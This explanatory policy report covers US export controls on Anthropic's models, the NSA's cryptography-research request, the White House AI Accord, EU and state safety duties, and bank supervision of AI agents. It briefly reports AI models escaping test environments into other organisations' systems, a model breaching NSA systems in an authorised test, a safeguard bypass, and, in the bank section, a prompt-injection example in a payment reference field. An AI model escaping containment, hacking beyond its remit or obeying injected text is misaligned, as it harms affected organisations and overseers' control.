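Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. That fear had some basis. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him in a private briefing that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* stressed that this was a drill on government networks and that the NSA has made no official statement about it. The public evidence is therefore Warner's recollection of what Rudd told him.

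Even if Warner's account is accurate, it describes what an unrestricted model can do. The case against Fable 5 depended on how much of that capability users could reach through the reported weakness in its safeguards. Anthropic said the bypass turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and called the episode a misunderstanding. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the company said that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

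Neither side has published enough to settle this. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the directive kept very little from foreign intelligence services, which could have used another model, and it took a useful tool away from American defenders. If the bypass gave access to most of Mythos 5's capabilities, a foreign service could have obtained them for the price of a subscription, and a few weeks' interruption would seem a small loss by comparison. The quick settlement suggests officials came to see the risk as manageable, though Anthropic may have strengthened its safeguards in the meantime.

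Many critics worried more about how the government had made its decision. Anthropic had already refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations but has to keep political favouritism out of the decision. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that another administration might have done the same to Mythos, but argued that this administration's record of punishing opponents gave little reason to trust it.

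Anthropic does not oppose a power to block models either, but it wants that power to rest on a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence. The dispute is therefore mainly about who decides, on what proof, and whether a developer can challenge the decision. The government could have met much of the criticism by giving Anthropic a written finding and a chance to respond before the shutdown, even if it had wanted to keep the technical details secret.

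### Does export law cover access to a model?

The directive was lawful only if export law covers AI models, remote access to a model counts as an export, and the provisions Lutnick cited allow a worldwide ban. Each of these points is open to dispute.

US export law covers commodities, software and technology. It defines technology, roughly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, extended controls to model weights but not to models themselves. Lutnick's letter did not identify what the two models were needed to develop, produce or use. The government has a respectable argument that export law should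 be able to reach weights, since someone can copy the file and carry it abroad, but Anthropic's customers don't receive the weights.

The harder question is whether access counts as an export. When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only an answer comes back. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no software code or technology is transferred. Businesses have relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still posts them on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now, although legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

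An agency can change its view, but courts usually expect it to explain why, and Lutnick's letter was a poor way to abandon a position held for about 17 years. The government could make a narrower argument about the model's answers, because working attack code that Fable 5 writes for a user abroad does cross the border. On Mondaq, Mayer Brown similarly interpreted the department's main concern as offensive outputs. This argument would more easily support a ban on such outputs than a ban on every use, including contract summaries.

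Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

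The department often sends letters of the second kind. According to a separate analysis on Just Security, they normally concern specific counterparties, such as a foreign company that may be involved in weapons programmes. This letter, however, covered every foreign national. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog described it as odd that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela to exclude people from everywhere else. The best reply is that if Anthropic cannot tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Canadian programmer, any foreign account might belong to the officer. That explains the breadth of the ban, but the same reasoning would let the department close almost any powerful online service to foreigners. The interim-control power looks like a better fit because it concerns a technology rather than particular countries,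 but it still requires an export.

The Harvard essay also raised an exception that might help Anthropic, which covers software that a company has already distributed widely. The exception does not clearly apply to Fable 5, because the model was open to the public but its users could only send it questions and never received a copy. The government would have trouble arguing this, however, because if access does not count as distributing the software, it is hard to see how the same access could count as exporting it.

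Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the directive set aside (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company also accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

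No ruling on the merits or general export rule on access to models has come to light. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could publish such a rule under the control list category for newly identified technologies. Developers would then know which technical features cause concern. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, the department can send another letter on the same theory. A business with foreign staff has to allow for this even if all its offices are in the United States. The shutdown also showed why customers need a plan for losing a model overnight.

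### Licensing without a licence

The Center for American Progress, which leans left, calls the early-access arrangement voluntary "in name only" and a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, reached much the same conclusion, although the two think tanks have very different politics. Ten days earlier, the Brennan Center (2026) had suggested that the Fable 5 ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

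The evidence for this view is the order of events. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a limited launch that it openly disliked. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products over a weekend. Still, one company's consent is weak evidence of a system. OpenAI may also have thought the request reasonable, and it described the limited launch as a short-term step.

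Developers sometimes stage releases without government pressure. On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would initially have access to the strongest of those capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI presented this as its own decision, much as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview in April.

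The best evidence for de facto licensing came on 6 December, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name the models or the legal power behind the decisions. If he is right, the arrangement goes well beyond the order, which provides for access and consultation but gives nobody a veto.

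An informal veto can leave a developer worse off than a formal one. A licensing statute would normally require the agency to state its reasons, and the developer could challenge a refusal in court. If an official instead asks the developer to delay a release and it agrees, there may be no decision for a judge to review. Customers can't tell from outside whether a model is delayed because the NSA objected or because the developer's engineers found a fault.

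The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address parts of the problem. The Center's proposal seems better than either the present arrangement or a ban on government intervention. The government may need to act quickly to stop a model that can break into power grids, but it can still disclose the decision afterwards.

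Officials who choose the first users of a model will tend to choose American ones, which is a further problem for customers outside the United States. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American, and so were the companies that first received GPT-5.6, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Writing from India, Reddy examined the same releases as a question of sovereignty over AI in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Even within the $60 billion bank, the New York office could have a new model while the euro-area lender is still waiting for it.

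### The NSA's request on cryptography research

By December the government's requests had moved from releases to research. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work on using AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages secret. It wanted any further work done by small, tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a report by the German outlet heise.

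VandeHei traced the request to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption in common use but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and finish it. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery and said there was no immediate danger.

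Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer cryptography that the US standards institute NIST adopted to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to these standards, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

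The statement did not mention a pause. It defended the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP inferred in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) that the companies were still running tests, while VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused.

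Banks need time to replace their encryption, so they benefit from an early warning, which nobody can give without first doing the research. But a written method for breaking current encryption would be extremely valuable to a thief, and the risk of theft grows with the number of people who can see it. Confining the work to small, well-guarded teams would reduce that risk and keep most of the benefit, so this part of the NSA's request is easier to defend than a complete pause. The June order offers little guidance because its early-access scheme covers models that a developer plans to release. The NSA has not publicly cited any legal power to stop a company from doing mathematical research.

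## Safety duties of developers and what their business customers can rely on

Most safety rules for frontier models apply to the developer, so business customers benefit only indirectly, for instance by reading what the developer has to publish when they decide how far to trust a model. How much that helps depends on what the business uses the model for. Suppose a hospital group with sites in California, New York and Ireland wants a model to read patients' records and draft discharge letters, including the list of medicines each patient should take at home. It asks its supplier for proof that the model is safe.

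### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the Accord in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page Accord.

Each company should have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator does its own check, and an independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company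 acts on them.

The passage on hacking followed disclosures by several AI developers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted by The Standard.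 The task force's own report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February, 120 days after the president announced the task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is awkward because auditors need a standard to audit against. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A hospital that asks for an audit report in February may find that none exists, even if its supplier has kept all its commitments. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* noted that the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so even a finished report could stay private.

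The seller may not have signed the Accord either. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. If the hospital gets Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's commitments still cover the model, but Amazon has made no commitments under the Accord about the cloud service.

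### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on similar matters. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and to give this documentation to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) on request. The provider must also give different information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

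activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, makes these duties more specific. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code's safety chapter defines "undue delay" in days. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed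 to the whole Code. *The Week in AI Governance*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Meta refused to sign and that xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

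The Commission can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand as much access as the provider's employees have, including to the weights, and require the provider to stop logging what the testers do. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Accord describes its auditor as independent but does not appear to set criteria for independence. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

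So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its AI Office sent the first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

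Those two companies may end up in court over which models the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, which would exclude the ones that escaped during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply to testing itself but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The hospital buys only released models, so the dispute matters little for its purchase, but it would matter if an escaped model broke into the hospital's network.

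### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does when a model reaches one of its own risk thresholds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The law does not prescribe any test. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, with a summary of its risk assessments. It can remove trade secrets and security details from both documents. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only a shorter release report.

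SB 53 and the Accord both let a company choose its controls. The main advantage of SB 53 is that a large developer must follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Regime | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
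|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No outside body named | None | None |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
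| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The state laws address catastrophic risks. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gives the wrong dose in one out of every thousand letters could hurt many patients over a year and still fall far short of that definition. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, and under the Code a single death can count.

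### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants one federal standard in place of state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to set conditions on states' federal broadband money. The list had to include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are largely disclosure laws, so a free-speech challenge is the most obvious threat to them.

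The order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by statute and a court can strike one down. The order therefore also asked White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. Congress has not passed such a statute, and no court is known to have blocked either law. Meanwhile, state lawmakers have kept introducing AI-related measures, some 370 this year by the Hoover Institution's count (2026).

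California's duties still apply, and New York's are due to start in January, but a hospital signing a five-year contract should allow for the possibility that Congress could override both. If the contract only requires the supplier to obey applicable state law, that clause would then protect the hospital much less. A clause that states the duty itself, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours, would be more likely to remain enforceable.

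### What an external audit can prove

Suppose a developer's controls require staff to test every new model for its ability to help with chemical weapons, and to get a senior manager's approval before releasing one that scores too high. An auditor picks 20 past releases, finds the test records and required approvals for all of them, and reports that the control is operating as intended. The report can be accurate even if the test is poor or the permitted score is far too high. It is still useful evidence that the company follows its own procedures, but it doesn't answer the hospital's question about the model itself.

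The Accord's text calls for an audit of this kind. In December, the White House described the auditor's job more broadly, saying the auditor would "monitor model safety". Business customers should rely on the Accord's narrower wording until they see what the auditors are hired to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies' clean reports may not mean the same thing.

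An auditor who tried to judge the models themselves would have no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in criticising a proposed framework for governing frontier AI. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model.

Even a perfect test for catastrophic risks wouldn't show whether the hospital's discharge letters are right. That depends on how its doctors abbreviate drug names, what instructions it gives the model and whether a pharmacist reads each letter before it goes out. Only the hospital can measure this. If it checks 300 randomly chosen letters and finds no dangerous errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of letters checked.) For a hospital group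 that sends 60,000 letters a year, that allows up to 600 letters with dangerous errors. To bring the limit down to six a year, staff would have to check about 30,000 letters without finding an error, and repeat much of that work when the supplier changed the model.

### What the hospital can obtain

In Europe, the hospital's rights depend on whether it builds its own AI system. If it connects the model to its records and runs the resulting system under its own name, it is the provider of an AI system, and the model's developer must give it information directly. If it buys finished letter-writing software, the developer must give that information to the software company, and the hospital has to ask that company for it.

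Assuming the group builds its own system, it can obtain the following:

- Under the Accord, it can read the public text and whatever the companies choose to announce. It has no right to see an audit report.
- Under the EU AI Act, its Irish hospitals can get the items in European Commission's *Annex XII*. These include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters and maximum input size, as well as what the hospital needs to integrate the model and information on the training and testing data. If the developer signed the Code's transparency chapter, the hospitals can ask for more and should normally have an answer within 14 days.
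- Under SB 53, it can read the developer's framework and release report, as anyone can. Incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.
- Under the RAISE Act, it will be able to read similar documents from January. They will probably add little to the Californian ones.

None of this includes an error rate for discharge letters. Annex XII also doesn't list the developer's own evaluation results, which go to the AI Office. The most useful provision may be a general one in Article 53, which requires the information to give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Under that provision, a developer that knows its model confuses similar drug names would have trouble explaining why it didn't tell them.

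If the developer did keep quiet, the hospital could complain to the AI Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. If the complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must let the hospital give its views before closing the proceedings without a decision. The complaint could lead to an investigation and a fine, but it would not itself win the hospital compensation. The American regimes offer even less, since only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties against a developer.

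### Self-policing and reliance

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) argues that self-policing suits a technology that changes this fast. Companies can adapt their controls to new models and hire an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The auditor may find a flaw in a company's process before anyone gets hurt. If someone does get hurt, the audit record will help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thinks the companies' promises are enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break them.

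The point about the FTC is weaker than the others. To show deception, the agency must prove that a statement is misleading, and it is hard to disprove a claim that controls are "robust". Cato itself asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action.

A former official who negotiated security agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States made a similar objection in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody can prove such a statement false. This is a little harsh, since the signatories also say at the end of the Accord that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which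 is closer to a promise. The December dates are better still, because anyone with access to the contracts can check whether Meta hired an auditor by the end of the year, though that wouldn't show whether the controls are any good.

Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. At least one signatory, Anthropic, had wanted more. About two weeks before the signing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation that would require transparency and outside audits from every US frontier company, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Even Cato concedes that a new developer could decline to follow the Accord.

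The critics have the stronger argument about reliance. The Accord may well make models safer, because a company that pays people to look for faults will probably find some. But the hospital can't plan around a benefit it can't see or claim. It would do better to put the promises in its contract, with a yearly audit report shared in confidence, prompt notice of serious incidents and a warning before the model changes. A large hospital group might get those terms, but a small clinic on a standard subscription will probably have to accept the supplier's.

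## How bank supervisors judge a bank's own use of AI agents

A bank is answerable to its supervisor for the results of using an AI model, whatever the model's developer has promised. US bank supervisors have no separate rulebook for AI. They judge an agent by the harm it could do in the job the bank has given it, and until November 2026 they had published very little about how they would assess that harm.

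### Technology-neutral supervision

Under technology-neutral supervision, authorities apply a firm's existing duties to whatever tools it uses. A bank that sends a customer's money to the wrong account owes that customer the same things whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI agent made the mistake. In April 2025, Rodney Hood, then acting head of the OCC, said that the same risk-based, technology-neutral principles should govern AI and other banking activities, according to Mondaq's *OCC's Hood Emphasized AI Oversight And Inclusion In Financial Services*.

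Examiners still have to look at the technology, because it changes how things go wrong. In a June 2024 speech, Hood's predecessor, Michael Hsu, compared AI with electronic trading. Traders first used computers for information, then as co-pilots, and finally let them trade. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he warned that the risks of weak controls increase sharply with each step, and said a bank should have controls and clear accountability before taking the next one. In a fraud department, software might first score a suspicious payment, then recommend releasing it, then release it. The bank's duties stay the same, but at the last step nobody checks the payment before the money leaves.

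With this approach, authorities don't have to define AI or rewrite their rules for every new model. But a broad duty to run a bank safely doesn't specify how many of an agent's decisions to check. Supervisors normally answer such questions in guidance.

### The gap in the model risk guidance

In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the main US guidance on banks' model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

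The OCC's new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The guidance discusses how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, which makes it less strict than its predecessor was reputed to be.

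The agencies left generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". At the $60 billion bank, the guidance covers the statistical program that gives each payment a fraud score, because that program is a model. It does not cover the agent that reads the score and decides whether to release the payment, even though the agent is the part that can lose the money.

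Agents were left out for a practical reason. A bank can validate a credit model by running it on old loans and comparing its predictions with what the borrowers did. The same application gets the same score each time, and the model stays the same until the bank changes it. A language model may respond differently to the same alert on another day, or after an update the bank didn't request. The OCC has since recognised that a one-off validation may not be enough for such systems, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

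Two weeks after the guidance came out, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, questioned whether the Fed's guidance on AI was "fit for the future". Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI in the meantime. The agencies planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow, in *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

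### What examiners were asking by October

Without waiting for the guidance, OCC and Federal Reserve staff had begun by June to ask in routine examinations where banks used AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report, quoted a source as saying that AI came up in every bank examination. One of the supervisors' main worries was that a tool might reach or infer data beyond its permissions. For example, a model with no access to the payroll file might still work out a manager's salary from tax forms and pension contributions.

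By October the FDIC was also questioning banks, and the three agencies had turned to AI agents. They asked about limits, approvals, records and shutdown, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, and whether people still take part in key decisions. They also asked whether banks use agents to find, rank and respond to cyber threats, and whether banks use models developed in China. Khaleej Times reported that the agencies asked some questions in writing and others in conversation. In Europe, supervisors were concentrating on recovery plans.

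These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the US agencies declined to comment. The accounts are still credible because the framework the OCC published three weeks later covers most of the same topics.

The $60 billion bank could switch off its fraud agent in a second, but suspicious payments would keep arriving. If the agent handles 2,000 alerts a day and a person needs five minutes for each, replacing it would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 24 people working seven-hour shifts. A bank with only four fraud analysts has no practical way to shut the agent down, because most alerts would go unreviewed.

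### The legal status of the OCC framework

The OCC issued its framework on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. According to the bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework supports examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI in normal business. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a supervisory framework specifically for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still applies to other models.

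The framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a separate AI risk appetite (a statement of how much risk the board will accept). Most of the text describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC says it doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, but Greenberg Traurig advises them to pay close attention to it when they design their own controls. That advice is sensible because Jones Day expects that examiners may refer to the framework in examinations.

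However, the OCC has recently made it harder for examiners to turn a criticism into a formal finding. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) announced a final rule, adopted with the FDIC in August, on when examiners may issue a matter requiring attention. Since 2 November, an examiner has needed either an actual violation of a banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that a possible future violation is not enough, although a practice can meet the financial-risk test before the bank loses any money.

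If an examiner finds that the fraud agent keeps no record of why it released each payment, the examiner can raise that as a weakness, but it probably wouldn't justify a formal finding on its own. A few hundred thousand dollars in mistaken releases would hardly threaten a $60 billion bank. The bank is more exposed if the missing records cause it to mishandle a customer's dispute under Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, because that could violate the rule. For a bank of this size, small failures that hurt customers may therefore carry more supervisory risk than their cost suggests.

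### The six pillars

The OCC's framework groups 16 components, most of them familiar areas of bank control, under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

A bank may define an agent's purpose before deployment, and again after any material change, by writing down what the agent is for, who can start it, which data and systems it can use and when a person has to step in. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests making these limits testable. For example, an examiner can test "may release domestic payments under $1,000 to accounts the customer has paid before" by looking for releases that break the limit, but "supports the fraud team" is too vague to test. Activity outside the approved purpose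 may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable, such as when an agent freezes a scammer's account without authority to freeze accounts.

Under the risk pillar, the bank considers what happens if the agent gets something wrong, which determines how strict the other controls should be. The OCC's tiers are a way to classify the consequences of an error.

Control has the most components: human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches the agent and can intervene. Either way, the reviewer needs the knowledge, authority and time to say no, and the OCC warns against reducing the role to "a nominal click".

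The cybersecurity component treats an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. One way to exploit them is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a fraudster could write in a payment's reference field that the customer has confirmed the transfer and the bank should release it. Prompt injection is a more serious problem for a fraud agent than for most software because the agent routinely has to read text written by fraudsters.

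Oversight covers accountability, performance monitoring and reporting. A bank might keep a full inventory of its AI uses, name an owner for each and report the important ones to senior management and the board. The OCC wants monitoring to cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. An agent that handles 99.9% of 2,000 daily alerts correctly still makes two mistakes a day, and one of them could involve a $5 million transfer.

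Resilience means containing and repairing failures. Banks have long planned for systems that stop working, but an agent can make errors while appearing to work normally. Arnold & Porter's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC wants banks to consider incorrect operation as well as loss of service. Safeguards include rate limits, circuit breakers that stop an agent when it behaves unusually, and a tested fallback. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), a bank may need to respond to an error by finding every affected customer, assessing each one's loss and having someone independent check the remedy.

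Assurance means using testing, documentation, internal audit and the management of outside suppliers to show that all this works. According to the National Law Review, the OCC encourages tests that account for invented facts, hostile inputs and different answers to similar prompts. A bank testing an agent on last year's alerts would therefore want to run each alert several times, reword some of them and plant false instructions in others.

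### A simple payment agent and a sophisticated drafting model

The OCC sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Crowell & Moring reproduces the typical features and examples of each.

| Tier | Typical features | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with partial or full autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agents; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
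| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
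| 4, low | Takes no direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; fully under human control | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance; employees' general questions |

The examples are only illustrations, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier. A bank has to weigh the factors itself: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers and finances, the system's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of its data, how well staff can explain its output, where the system comes from and what else depends on it.

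A bank might use a simple agent, with no machine learning, that pays the bank's own suppliers whenever an invoice matches a purchase order. It might also use a frontier model to draft training material and meeting agendas for staff, who edit everything before they use it. The model has no customer data and can't send anything.

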